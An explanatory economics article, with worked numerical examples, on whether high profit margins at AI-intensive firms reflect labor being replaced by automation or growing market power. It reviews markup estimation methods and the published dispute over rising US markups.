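# Labor Substitution or Market Power: Identifying the Source of High Profits in AI-Intensive Firms

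## What a high profit margin can be made of

A profit margin is the share of a firm's revenue that remains after it has paid its costs. Economists have four main explanations for the high margins of some firms that build artificial intelligence or use it heavily. The firm may have replaced paid workers with cheaper software. It may face so little competition that it can charge well above cost. It may be more productive than its rivals and have taken their customers. Or the apparent profit may repay earlier spending, on software or on training a model, that the firm's accountants never recorded as an investment. A competition authority needs to know which explanation is right because its job is to address weak competition, not high productivity. A government that wants to tax the gains from automation also needs to know, so that it can identify those gains.

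All four explanations try to account for the low and falling national labor share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In US nonfarm business, the labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous low was set one quarter earlier, as the Bureau reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter.

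### One firm, several margins

A firm with yearly revenue of $100 million might spend $45 million on labor and $27 million on materials, and have capital costs of $18 million. Most firms own their equipment and pay no rent on it, but owning it is still costly because machines wear out and the money invested in them could have earned a return elsewhere. Economists measure this cost as the *user cost of capital*, which is the value of the assets times the sum of the return investors require and the depreciation rate. If the assets are worth $120 million, investors require 10 percent a year and the assets lose 5 percent of their value a year, the user cost is 15 percent of $120 million, or $18 million.

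Total cost is then 90, and the remaining 10 is *pure profit*, the revenue left after all costs, including a normal return on capital. The same firm's accounts would show an operating profit of 22, because they deduct depreciation, here 6, but not the return that shareholders require. By the same arithmetic, a firm with an operating margin of 12 percent might earn no pure profit. The pure profit figure is also partly a guess, because nobody observes the required return. If that return is 8 percent instead of 10, pure profit rises from 10 to 12.4.

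*Gross margin*, the figure investors quote most often, is the share of revenue left after subtracting the costs that accountants assign directly to what the firm sold. This firm's gross margin is 28 percent if they assign all the labor and materials this way, but 43 percent if they class 15 of the labor cost as administration, even though the business is the same in both cases.

The *markup* is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, so a markup of 1.25 means a price 25 percent above marginal cost. In the research review *Markups and Markdowns*, Syverson (2024) treats it as the most direct measure of market power in the textbook sense, a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells. A firm has this power when rivals do not force its price down to marginal cost. Market power moves money from customers to owners, and it also does harm by preventing sales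 that would benefit both sides. If one more unit costs 80 to make and sells for 100, a customer willing to pay 90 goes without it.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, as Syverson warns. Some economists report the gap between price and marginal cost as a share of the price, which turns a markup of 1.25 into 20 percent. A "25 percent markup" in one paper and a "20 percent margin" in another may therefore describe the same gap.

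### How costs reveal the markup

Prices are often public, but marginal costs almost never are, so economists have to infer them. Most of the recent evidence uses a method that goes back to papers Robert Hall published between 1986 and 1990. It assumes little more than that firms minimize their costs.

Suppose the firm wants one more unit of output and gets it by buying more materials. The extra cost is the price of a kilo of materials divided by the output that one more kilo yields. If a kilo costs 3 and yields a quarter of a unit, marginal cost is 12. The firm could also have got the extra unit by hiring more labor, and a firm that minimizes its costs must arrive at the same 12 by that route. If labor could do it for 10, the firm would hire more people and buy less material until the two figures met. So for any input $X$ that the firm can adjust freely, with price $W$ and marginal product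 $MP$ (the output from one more unit of the input),

$$W = MC \times MP.$$

Now multiply both sides by the quantity of the input, $X$, and divide both by revenue, which is price times output, $PY$:

$$\frac{WX}{PY} = \frac{MC}{P}\times\frac{MP \cdot X}{Y}.$$

The left side is the input's *revenue share*, $s$: spending on the input divided by revenue. The first term on the right is one over the markup. The second is the input's *output elasticity*, $\theta$, the percentage rise in output from using one percent more of the input. Rearranged, with $\mu$ for the markup,

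$$\mu = \frac{\theta}{s}.$$

Syverson explains that the elasticity in the formula captures what an input lets the firm make and sell, while the share captures how much of its revenue the firm spends on that input. A firm that sold at marginal cost would spend a share of revenue on each input equal to its elasticity. When the share is smaller, the gap reflects the markup. The derivation assumes nothing about customers or rivals, so economists can apply the formula to thousands of firms at once. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, stress that although revenue shares come from the accounts, the elasticities have to be estimated, and every error in the estimate carries over to the markup.

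A second relation connects the markup to pure profit. Multiply and divide by average cost, $AC$:

$$\mu = \frac{P}{MC} = \frac{P}{AC}\times\frac{AC}{MC}.$$

Price over average cost is the same as revenue over total cost, and that equals $1/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is pure profit as a share of revenue. Average over marginal cost measures *returns to scale*, $\nu$, the percentage rise in output when all inputs rise by one percent. (If doubling everything more than doubles output, the next unit is cheaper than the average one.) Hence

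$$\frac{\nu}{\mu} = 1 - \pi.$$

The example firm has a pure profit share of 10 percent. If its returns are constant, so that $\nu = 1$, its markup must be $1/0.9$, or 1.11. If the firm also takes input prices as given, each input's elasticity equals its share of total cost, so the elasticities don't have to be estimated. For materials, the elasticity is 27/90, or 0.30, and dividing it by the revenue share of 0.27 gives a markup of 1.11 again. Labor gives the same markup, 0.50/0.45.

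A firm with increasing returns to scale can have a high markup and no profit. For example, a software publisher might sell each copy of a program for 100. Delivering and supporting a copy costs 80, and writing the program cost another 20 per copy at current sales. The markup and returns to scale are both 1.25, and profit is zero. Such a firm must charge more than marginal cost to stay in business. Fernald and colleagues therefore caution against inferring high profits from high markups, or a rising markup from a rising profit share. This caution applies especially to firms that train AI models, because they spend heavily before the first sale.

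Profit can also come from the firm's dealings with its own workers. A worker with few other employers to turn to may accept a wage below what she adds to revenue, and economists call that gap a *markdown*. Its size depends on how many workers the firm would lose by paying less. In Syverson's derivation the ratio for labor becomes

$$\frac{\theta_L}{s_L} = \mu\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

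where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when the firm raises its wage by one percent. With $\varepsilon = 4$, a worker who earns 40 adds 50 to revenue. A firm like this could sell at marginal cost in a fiercely competitive market and still show a ratio of 1.25 on labor, along with a real profit. The profit identity then needs an extra term, because some of the profit comes out of wages instead of prices.

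### Who keeps the 20 that the firm no longer pays in wages

Now the example firm adopts AI. Its wage bill drops from 45 to 25, and it pays an outside company 10 for AI services. Materials still cost 27 and capital 18. Output stays fixed, as does the price, so revenue remains 100. Costs have fallen to 80 and pure profit has doubled to 20. Under constant returns the markup is now 100/80, or 1.25. (Gross margin climbs from 28 to 38 percent, or to 48 percent if the accountants book the AI subscription as overhead.)

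The markup rose although the firm never raised its price. The formula gives the same result if the elasticities are updated for the new technology. The elasticity of materials is now 27/80, which divided by 0.27 gives 1.25. Using the old elasticities would give the wrong markup, a problem that comes up again with the technology explanation.

The firm saved 20 in wages. It keeps 10 of that, the AI supplier receives the other 10 and customers get nothing. This split resulted from the price staying at 100, but the price could have changed. The table varies only the price, holding output and all costs fixed. Its last column gives labor's share of the firm's income, where income is revenue minus what the firm pays other companies for materials and AI. Before adoption, that share was 45 out of 73, or 62 percent.

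| Price after adoption | Gain to customers | Gain to AI supplier | Change in adopter's profit | Adopter's profit | Markup | Labor's part of firm's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (unchanged) | 0 | 10 | +10 | 20 | 1.25 | 40% |
| 90 (cost saving passed on in full) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.125 | 47% |
| 88.9 (old markup kept) | 11.1 | 10 | −1.1 | 8.9 | 1.11 | 48% |
| 80 (price equals cost) | 20 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 1.00 | 58% |

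The three gains add up to 20 in every row. If competition is exactly as strong as it was before, the third row is the natural benchmark, because the firm then charges its old markup of 1.11 on its new cost of 80. Its price would be 88.9 and its profit 8.9. The actual profit of 20 is 11.1 higher because the firm did not pass on its saving, which includes the 10 by which costs fell and the 1.1 of markup it used to earn on those costs.

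Profit reaches 20 only when the firm both replaces labor and has the market power to keep the saving. Without the AI there is no saving, so profit stays at 10. If the firm uses the AI but rivals push the price down to 90 or lower, the saving goes to customers and profit is again 10 or less. Replacing labor creates the saving and competition determines who keeps it, so the margin can't be divided between the two causes, say 60 percent to one and 40 percent to the other, until someone specifies a benchmark. The last column is also relevant to the national figures. Labor's share of the firm's income falls in all four rows, even where the price equals cost, though it falls much further where the firm keeps the saving.

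A firm whose cost falls from 90 to 80 might leave its price at 100 because its customers have become less sensitive to price. A firm that maximizes profit sets a markup of $|\eta|/(|\eta|-1)$, where $\eta$ is the percentage change in its sales when it raises its price by one percent. A markup of 1.11 corresponds to $|\eta| = 10$ and a markup of 1.25 to $|\eta| = 5$, so customers would have to become half as sensitive to price. Another possible explanation is that the next-cheapest rival has not adopted AI and cannot sell below 100. Then 100 is the price that keeps the rival out at either cost, and the measured markup rises from 1.11 to 1.25 without any change in how hard firms compete.

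That situation should not last, as economists since Ricardo have expected. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), he wrote that whoever first used a new machine would make "great profits for a time". As the machine came into general use, competition would bring the price down to the cost of production and the gain would go to consumers. (In the same chapter he withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits workers as well, but he kept his view of the capitalist's profits.) The rows of the table, from top to bottom, roughly follow Ricardo's sequence, though a firm that earned a pure profit before the machine arrived already had some protection and might stop at 88.9.

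A temporary lead and lasting market power can therefore look identical in a single year's accounts, with a price of 100 and a cost of 80 in both cases. If the price is still 100 several years later, after rivals have had time to copy the technology, something is holding them back, perhaps data that only the adopter has or customers who cannot easily switch. Economists sometimes call markups "good" when they reward innovation and "bad" when they reflect barriers to entry. Fernald and colleagues point out that the markup formula cannot separate the two, since it holds whatever the cause, and they cite work arguing that good markups can turn into bad ones when a successful innovator uses its position to shut others out.

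Some early evidence suggests that customers get part of the saving. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, by Highfill and Samuels, uses the industry accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and finds that AI intensity is associated with lower prices for purchasers, partly because labor and materials contribute less to costs. The association may exist only because industries with falling costs also happened to take up AI. Still, it counts against treating the first row of the table as the normal case.

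### Firms that use AI and firms that sell it

In the example, half of the wage saving went to the AI supplier, which appears in the adopter's accounts only as a cost. An *AI adopter* uses AI to make or sell something else, while an *AI supplier* sells the models, chips or computing capacity. The OECD's paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) is organized around a similar split between users and developers, because AI affects competition differently in the two groups. The OECD found no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. But AI patenting was associated with faster markup growth, especially in the information and communications sector, where AI is the product.

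Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions. Waddell and Weitz, two members of that team who work at the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, describe most adopters as renting intangible capital (lasting assets without physical form, such as software and trained models) from the companies upstream. Rivals can buy the same subscription, so an adopter with no other advantage should lose its lead quickly. An adopter that has reorganized its work around the tool, or feeds it data that nobody else has, may keep its lead longer. The example also seems narrower than real adoption, since the executives attributed their productivity gains more to new products and demand than to cost cutting.

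How the adopter and the supplier divide the saving depends on competition among suppliers. The example firm would pay up to 20 for a service that saves it 20 in wages, and a supplier with no rivals could charge nearly that much. The adopter's wage bill would be 20 lower, but its total costs would be back at about 90, leaving the same ordinary profit of 10 and markup of 1.11 as before it adopted AI. The saving would go to the supplier as revenue, and how much of that was pure profit would depend on what the supplier had spent on training its models.

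Suppose instead that the supplier charges 10 for a service that costs it 5 to provide, a markup of 2. The adopter treats the 10 as a cost and adds its own markup of 1.25, so customers pay 12.5 for something that cost 5 to produce. Economists call this double marginalization. Fernald and colleagues argue that a supplier's markup is likely to do more damage than a markup on consumer goods, because it acts as a tax on production and changes how firms make things. If the supplier raised its price to 22, the adopter would go back to paying people 20 for the work, even though AI could do it for 5. But large markups need not distort production this way when firms negotiate long contracts directly with their suppliers, as many do.

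## The view that high margins reflect market power

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) provides the leading evidence that American firms have gained market power. It calculates that the average markup of US listed companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, and links the rise to higher profits and a lower labor share. The data end before companies began to adopt generative AI. But the method needs only company accounts, so it is the obvious one to try on AI-intensive firms, and its weaknesses would affect those results too.

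### From whole industries to single firms

Robert Hall, who worked out how to infer a markup from costs, applied the idea to industries and to growth rates. His equation was

$$\Delta y = \mu\,\Delta x + \Delta a,$$

where $\Delta y$ is the growth of output, $\Delta x$ is the growth of all inputs, each weighted by its revenue share, and $\Delta a$ is the growth of productivity. When firms charge a markup, revenue shares understate what the inputs contribute, so output seems to grow faster than the inputs can explain. If weighted inputs grow by 2 percent, output grows by 2.2 percent and productivity has not changed, the markup is 1.1. Productivity usually does change, though, and firms hire more when it improves. Hall and the economists who followed him therefore looked for swings in demand that had nothing to do with an industry's productivity, such as changes in military spending.

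Hall's first markup estimates were large, between two and four, as Fernald and colleagues recount. He had measured output as value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, and later work showed that this biases the estimate when firms charge markups. Studies that used gross output, which includes those purchases, mostly found markups of only 3 to 6 percent. Susanto Basu and John Fernald found that from 1959 to 1989 pure profit averaged about 3 percent of revenue and the typical firm had roughly constant returns to scale. Together these imply a markup of about 1/0.97, or 1.03, which fits that range.

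In 2012, Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski argued that growth rates could not be used to estimate a separate markup for each firm. Year-to-year changes in a single firm's accounts contain a lot of measurement error, and a national event like a military buildup does little to explain why one firm grew more than another. They proposed applying the markup formula to a single flexible input and estimating that input's output elasticity from the levels of output and inputs. According to Fernald and colleagues, when De Loecker and Warzynski tried both methods on the same firms, the growth-rate method still gave fairly modest markups and their own method gave larger ones. So the low industry figures are not just a result of using industry data.

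### How the estimate of 1.61 comes about

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger applied this method to Compustat, a database of listed companies' accounts. Their main sample has about 248,000 yearly observations from 1955 to 2016. Listed companies are few, but in 2000 they employed 29 percent of US private-sector workers.

1. The flexible input is cost of goods sold (COGS), the accounting category for expenses that a company ties directly to what it sold, including materials, production wages and energy. Selling, general and administrative expense (SG&A) counts as overhead, which the firm pays however much it produces.
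2. COGS divided by sales gives the revenue share.
3. The output elasticity of COGS comes from a regression of sales on COGS and capital, run separately for each of 22 broad sectors and for a moving five-year window. It takes the Cobb-Douglas form, which gives every firm in a sector the same elasticity. A firm that has a productive year both sells more and buys more inputs, so a naive regression would credit the inputs with gains that came from productivity. The authors correct for this by inferring productivity from investment, on the reasoning that of two firms with equal capital the more productive one invests more. They also use the previous year's COGS, which this year's surprises cannot have affected.
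4. The elasticity divided by the revenue share is the firm's markup, and the economy-wide figure is the average across firms, weighted by sales.

The average markup was 1.34 in the 1960s, fell to 1.21 by 1980 and then rose to 1.61. Almost all of the rise came from the ratio of sales to COGS. Fixing the output elasticity at 0.85 for every firm and year barely changed the pattern. For a single firm with that elasticity, a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 means that COGS falls from 70 to 53 cents of each dollar of sales.

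They also estimated the elasticity in other ways. One used the share of COGS in total cost, which equals the elasticity under constant returns. Another added overhead to the regression as a third productive input, since more salespeople or better logistics managers may also raise output.

| Source of the output elasticity | Average markup, 1980 | Average markup, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas regression on COGS and capital | 1.21 | 1.61 |
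| Cost shares | 1.29 | 1.73 |
| Cobb-Douglas regression with overhead as an input | 0.98 | 1.32 |

The markup rises by 34 to 44 points in every row. The levels are less reliable, since a markup of 0.98 would mean that the average listed company of 1980 sold below marginal cost. The rise shrinks to about 20 points if the elasticities come from cost shares and overhead also counts as an input. This combination rules out any growth in returns to scale, which De Loecker and colleagues think is wrong because returns to scale rose in their regressions. The first two rows agree partly because both methods use one elasticity for a whole sector.

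The median markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile of sales rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the rise in the average came from sales shifting toward firms that already had high markups, and the rest came mostly from higher markups at given firms. The researchers had expected technology companies to account for much more of the increase than other sectors, but most of it occurred within industries across the economy.

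This skew also explains part of the gap with industry data. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100, one has costs of 90 and the other 50, and the elasticity is one. Their markups are 1.11 and 2, which average 1.56. Industry data combine the firms, so sales of 200 over costs of 140 give a markup of 1.43. The difference between the average and combined markups grows as the firms differ more. When De Loecker and colleagues combined their firms into industries, the markup rose only from about 1.15 to 1.35, half the increase in the firm-level average.

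### From markups to profits and the labor share

A high markup may only cover overhead, so De Loecker and colleagues also estimated pure profit. They subtracted COGS, SG&A and a user cost of capital from sales, setting the user cost at the federal funds rate minus inflation plus 12 percent for depreciation and risk. The average profit rate rose from about 1 percent of sales in 1980 to about 8 percent in 2016. Overhead also grew, from 15 to 21 percent of total cost, but markups rose by more than enough to cover it. The stock market value of listed companies also rose, from less than half to more than one and a half times their yearly sales.

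The paper acknowledges that this profit might be illusory. If firms spent heavily on starting up before they entered the database, their later profits may only repay that spending. The paper reasons that firms that can enter a market freely should expect no pure profit over their whole life, so these hidden costs would have to have risen from 1 to 8 percent of later sales since 1980. Some of that spending could be early research and development. The explanation that attributes high profits to unrecorded investment relies on spending of this kind.

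The link to wages follows from the markup formula. Applied to labor and turned around, it becomes

$$\frac{\text{wage bill}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{\theta_L}{\mu},$$

so when the markup goes up and labor's output elasticity $\theta_L$ stays the same, the wage bill shrinks as a share of revenue. De Loecker and colleagues use this to explain why the US labor share fell from about 62 to 56 percent after 1980. They doubt the main rival account, in which cheaper machines replaced workers. Cheaper machines lower the labor share only if firms can swap capital for labor easily, and most studies find that they cannot. They also report that capital's share of sales fell, from around 12 percent to between 8 and 10, where replacement would lead one to expect a rise. That second argument has less force for AI, because a firm that rents an AI service records an operating expense and no capital at all.

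Their firm-level evidence is more limited, because fewer than one in eight observations include a wage bill. In those observations, a firm with a 10 percent higher markup has a labor share 2 to 2.4 percent lower, while the formula with a fixed $\theta_L$ predicts a fall of about 9 percent. Either the markups are measured with a lot of noise, or firms with high markups also differ in how much labor their technology needs. If the technology differs, the regression cannot separate market power from automation.

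### Whether an average markup of 1.6 is plausible

The macroeconomist Susanto Basu objected in 2019 that the estimate had impossible implications for the economy. If the economy were a single firm with a markup of 1.61 and constant returns to scale, its pure profit would be 1 − 1/1.61, or 38 percent of sales, but measured pure profit was 8 percent.

The problem gets worse in terms of value added, the unit in which economists measure national income. Take a firm with revenue of 100 that spends 50 on inputs from other firms, in fixed proportion to its output. A markup of 1.6 puts the marginal cost of that output at 62.5. Purchased inputs account for 50 of this, which leaves 12.5 for the labor and capital that the firm itself adds. But its value added sells for 50, four times as much. In general, with $s_M$ for purchased inputs as a share of revenue,

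$$\mu^V = \mu\,\frac{1-s_M}{1-\mu s_M},$$

and with $\mu = 1.6$ and $s_M = 0.5$ the result is 4. Under constant returns, labor and capital together would then receive a quarter of value added. Labor alone receives more than half, so the return on capital would have to be negative. Fernald and colleagues say that a value-added markup of this size would "strain credulity" as a parameter of the whole economy.

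De Loecker and colleagues answer the profit version of the objection with two corrections. First, Basu leaves out fixed costs, which part of the gap between price and marginal cost covers. Including them lowers the implied profit rate for 2016 from 38 to 20 percent. Second, Basu treats the average markup as if a single firm charged it. In the two-firm example, profits before overhead are 10 and 50 percent of sales, an average of 30 percent, but the average markup of 1.56 would suggest 36 percent. Calculating profits firm by firm lowers the 38 percent rate to 24 percent. Both corrections together give 5 percent, close to the measured 8 percent.

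The second correction also weakens the figure of 4. A firm with a markup of 2.5 has a marginal cost of 40 on every 100 of sales, so it cannot be spending 50 on inputs that vary with output, and no economy could consist of average firms in Basu's sense. Still, aggregation alone is not enough. Adding up the same firms' accounts by industry gives a markup of 1.35, which the formula turns into about 2.1. Under constant returns, labor and capital would then share 48 percent of value added, which is still less than labor's actual share alone. The reply therefore depends on a large part of overhead being fixed. The match between 5 and 8 percent does not settle whether it is, because both numbers use the same accounts and treat SG&A as fixed. If much of SG&A rises with sales, it belongs in marginal cost and the markup itself is lower. This objection comes up again with unrecorded investment.

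### The dispute over the missing companies

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) make the most damaging challenge, which accepts the method but disputes the sample. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a comment on the 2020 article of the same title, they reran the original code and found that it dropped all 33,422 observations with no figure for capital, then the 63,572 remaining ones with no figure for SG&A, 27.4 percent of the data in total. The 2020 article states that the markup calculation requires only sales and COGS. An appendix table describes the main sample as observations with sales, COGS and SG&A, but it doesn't show how many companies were dropped.

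Of the sample restrictions, only the exclusion of companies that don't report SG&A changes the results. US accounting rules do not require companies to report SG&A as a separate line, and Ford, Delta, UPS and Citigroup, among others, have not done so consistently. Companies without the line have lower measured markups, and the difference has widened over time, so excluding them raises the estimated trend in markups. They account for about a third of sales in the information sector, which includes much of the software industry.

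With the missing companies restored, the average markup rises slowly until 2008 and then sharply, to about the level in the original article. Nearly all of the jump after 2008 comes from finance and insurance. Compustat counts the interest a lender earns as sales but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as COGS, which greatly inflates lenders' measured markups. The measured markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, went from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

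De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that the new results come entirely from outliers in one industry, pharmaceuticals, according to their abstract, which the blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*. They argue that some small drug companies report costs but almost no sales, which produces implausible elasticities for the broad manufacturing sector that includes them and distorts the average for the whole economy. They add that their original finding holds under different sample restrictions and other ways of estimating the elasticities for those companies.

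Benkard and colleagues tested this by dropping the entire pharmaceutical industry, and the result hardly changed. They say the reply removed only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with very high markups. Even with that selective removal, the rise is half the size of the original, according to himaginary's summary of the rejoinder.

The two sides also disagree about a check against the US Economic Census, which covers private companies as well as listed ones. De Loecker and colleagues found that manufacturing markups in the census rose from about 1.55 in 1977 to 1.8 in 2012, and took this as confirmation of their results. Benkard and colleagues compared growth since 1980 and found that the census series for manufacturing is closer to the full Compustat sample than to the restricted one. For wholesale trade, the comparison supports neither side's estimates, because the census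 calculation gives a markup of 14 in 1982 and 6 in 2012, while the markup for listed wholesalers stayed at about 1.15.

The evidence so far favors Benkard and colleagues on the size of the rise in markups, but their full sample may have a flaw. They find that the same company reports COGS nearly a quarter higher in years when it shows no SG&A. One possible reason is that it records its overhead under COGS in those years. If so, its low markup is partly due to bookkeeping, and a sample that includes it mixes two definitions of cost. That would depress the level of markups more than the trend, because the share of companies that report SG&A has stayed near 80 percent since 1970.

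In the full sample, the gap between the highest markups and the rest still widens, though by about half as much as in the original results, and sales still move toward firms with high markups. But the full sample does not show individual firms raising their markups, as the original results did. Outside finance, the markups of existing firms fell on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition. Benkard and colleagues think it more likely that activity shifted toward new technologies that use more capital, or toward new markets with less competition.

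### Applying the method to AI-intensive firms

De Loecker and colleagues infer market power when a firm earns higher profits, and they say they are agnostic about its source. The firm in the earlier example that replaced workers with AI, kept its price at 100 and doubled its profit would count as having gained market power, even if its rivals competed as hard as ever. In a companion model with Simon Mongey, De Loecker and Eeckhout attribute the rise in markups to both technology and changes in market structure, and they estimate that the net effect on welfare is negative. On their account, labor substitution and market power can both occur in the same firm.

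In their recent survey, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout argue that markups rose because market shares shifted and spending on variable inputs shrank relative to sales, while output elasticities did not rise. For a firm that adopts AI, the elasticity is the number most likely to be wrong. Suppose the example firm had booked all its labor and materials, 72 in total, as COGS. Its elasticity was 72/90, or 0.8, and its markup was 1.11. It then replaces 20 of labor with an AI subscription that costs 10 and is booked as SG&A, so COGS drops to 52. Competition forces it to pass on the saving, so it keeps the same markup on the lower cost and its price falls to 88.9. An elasticity estimated for the whole sector, where most firms still work the old way, stays near 0.8. The formula now gives a markup of 0.8 × 88.9/52, or 1.37, though the firm's true markup is still 1.11.

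## The view that margins rose because technology replaced labor

Economists who attribute high margins to technology suspect that outdated output elasticities distort much of the evidence for market power. The same error put the example firm's markup at 1.37 instead of 1.11. In their view, firms have gained little power over prices, and less of their revenue goes to workers because they need less labor than they used to.

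### Work as a set of tasks

Much of this work builds on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, a firm makes its product by completing many tasks, such as welding, invoicing and answering customers. Capital (machines or software) does some of them and people do the rest. Automation moves a task from people to capital.

Suppose the tasks run from 0 to 1, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows along the line, and the firm has automated every task up to $\alpha$. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, write labor's share of the firm's cost as

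$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = \frac{\Gamma^{\ell}(\alpha)\,w^{1-\eta}}{\Gamma^{k}(\alpha)+\Gamma^{\ell}(\alpha)\,w^{1-\eta}}.$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $\Gamma^{\ell}$ is the sum of the tasks left to people, weighted by how good people are at them, and $\Gamma^{k}$ is the same sum for automated tasks, weighted by how good machines are at them. $\eta$ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. When $\alpha$ rises, $\Gamma^{\ell}$ shrinks, $\Gamma^{k}$ grows and labor's share of cost falls. Under constant returns that share is also labor's output elasticity, so automation lowers the elasticity even if the firm's product market doesn't change.

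Labor's share of revenue equals its output elasticity divided by the markup, so either a lower elasticity or a higher markup can reduce the share. De Loecker and colleagues favored the markup explanation, partly because of evidence that firms cannot easily substitute capital for labor.

In the task model, the effect of cheaper machines on labor's share of cost depends on which tasks the machines get better at. Suppose capital makes up 23 percent of cost, as it does for manufacturing in Hubmer and Restrepo's starting year of 1982, and wages stay fixed. If machines become 10 percent cheaper at tasks they already do, as when a better tractor replaces an old one, those tasks take up less of the firm's cost and labor's share rises by about 1.2 percent. If machines become 10 percent cheaper at tasks that people still do, the firm automates more of them and labor's share falls by about 1.2 percent.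 A fall in price across all tasks has both effects, and with these numbers they cancel. Economists who estimate substitution from wage differences between regions find that it is weak, but higher wages don't give a region machines that can do new tasks. Hubmer and Restrepo count large language models among the advances that widen the range of tasks software can do.

### Three estimates for one firm

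AI cut the example firm's wage bill from 45 to 25 while its price stayed at 100. Before adoption, the firm's output elasticities were 0.50 for labor and 0.30 for materials. The fourth column of this table shows the results if an analyst still uses those elasticities after adoption. The updated elasticities are each input's share of the new total cost of 80, which includes the AI service.

| Input | Share of revenue after adoption | Old elasticity | Markup from old elasticity | Updated elasticity | Markup from updated elasticity |
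|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |
| Materials | 0.27 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.3375 | 1.25 |
| Both together | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.54 | 0.65 | 1.25 |

The labor estimate is far too high because the old elasticity still includes work that the AI has taken over. The materials estimate is too low because materials are now a larger share of a smaller total cost. The materials estimate happens to equal the markup before adoption, so an analyst who looked only at materials would conclude that the markup had not changed.

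The errors remain if competition forces the firm to pass its cost saving on to customers. At a price of 88.9, the true markup is still 1.11, but the markup estimated with the old elasticities is 1.78 using labor and 0.99 using materials. Anyone relying on the labor estimate would conclude that the firm's market power had risen steeply when it had not changed.

Automation can also raise the operating margin that investors see. Suppose the firm buys an AI system worth 66.7 instead of renting one. At the 15 percent used for the firm's other assets, the system costs 10 a year, but the accounts deduct only the 3.3 of depreciation. At the price of 88.9, operating profit is 27.6, or 31 percent of revenue, compared with 22 percent before adoption. Pure profit is still 10 percent of revenue. The higher operating margin compensates the owners for the additional capital they have invested.

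### Large firms automate first

The fall in labor's share is concentrated in a small number of firms. In US manufacturing, labor's share of value added fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, while the share at the median firm rose from 71 to 74 percent. If cheaper machines had led every firm to automate, the median firm's share should have fallen too. Many economists therefore concluded that automation was not the main cause and that sales had moved to large firms with high markups.

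Hubmer and Restrepo answer that automating a task has a fixed cost. A carmaker that wants robots to weld must pay engineers to reorganize the plant and program the robots, which costs about the same however many cars it makes. Suppose software halves the cost of handling invoices, and installing it costs the equivalent of $2 million a year. A firm that spends $20 million a year on handling invoices would gain $8 million a year, while one that spends $1 million would lose $1.5 million, so it keeps its clerks. As large firms automate, wages rise across the economy, and the small firm's labor share rises because it still needs its clerks.

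Census survey data on 300,000 US firms fit this account. Between 2016 and 2018, the largest 1 percent of firms in an industry were 1.71 times as likely to use robots, specialized software, dedicated equipment or AI as firms somewhat above the median size. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimated the output elasticity of capital for listed companies. Unlike De Loecker and colleagues, they let it differ by firm size. Between 1960–1979 and 2000–2016, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31 among the largest manufacturers and from 0.09 to 0.17 among the largest firms outside manufacturing. It changed much less among small firms.

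Hubmer and Restrepo built a model of manufacturing that starts in 1982 with every firm equally automated and charging a markup of 1.15. In the model, capital prices fall by about two-thirds by 2012, in line with official price data adjusted for quality. Price data don't show how much of that fall applied to tasks people still did, so they chose the amount that reproduces the 20-point drop in the labor share. They set the fixed cost to match the survey's figure of 1.71.

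Hubmer and Restrepo's model also reproduces some facts that they did not build into it. The median firm's labor share falls by only half a point, and the capital elasticity of large firms rises by 0.20, as it did among listed companies. Without the fixed cost, the median labor share would fall by 20 points. But markups cannot change in this version of the model, so automation has to explain the whole decline in the labor share. Hubmer and Restrepo therefore call these "possibility results".

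A second version lets markups rise with firm size and adds a rival cause, wider market access. When firms can reach more customers, for example through online platforms, each customer can choose among more firms. Every firm then has to lower its markup, but sales shift toward the largest firms, whose markups are high. The table shows the effect each cause would have had alone between 1982 and 2012. The effects do not add up exactly because the causes interact.

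| | Manufacturing | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Change in labor share, data | −19.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Effect of cheaper capital alone | −20.9 points | −12.2 points |
| Effect of wider market access alone | +0.4 points | −2.2 points |
| Change in the sector's markup, both causes | +1.4% | +5.1% |

Cheaper capital accounts for all of the decline in labor's share in manufacturing. Wider market access accounts for about a fifth of the decline in retail, but about 90 percent of the rise in the leading retailers' share of sales. It had little effect on labor's share in wholesale trade, utilities and transportation.

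These results show that automation could have lowered the labor share by this much, but they are weaker evidence that it did. Hubmer and Restrepo allow only two causes, automation and market access, so they attribute to automation whatever market access doesn't explain. Their model also has no force that weakens competition, such as laxer merger control, because market access strengthens it. De Loecker and colleagues do nearly the reverse, since their elasticities hardly change and they attribute the rest to the markup.

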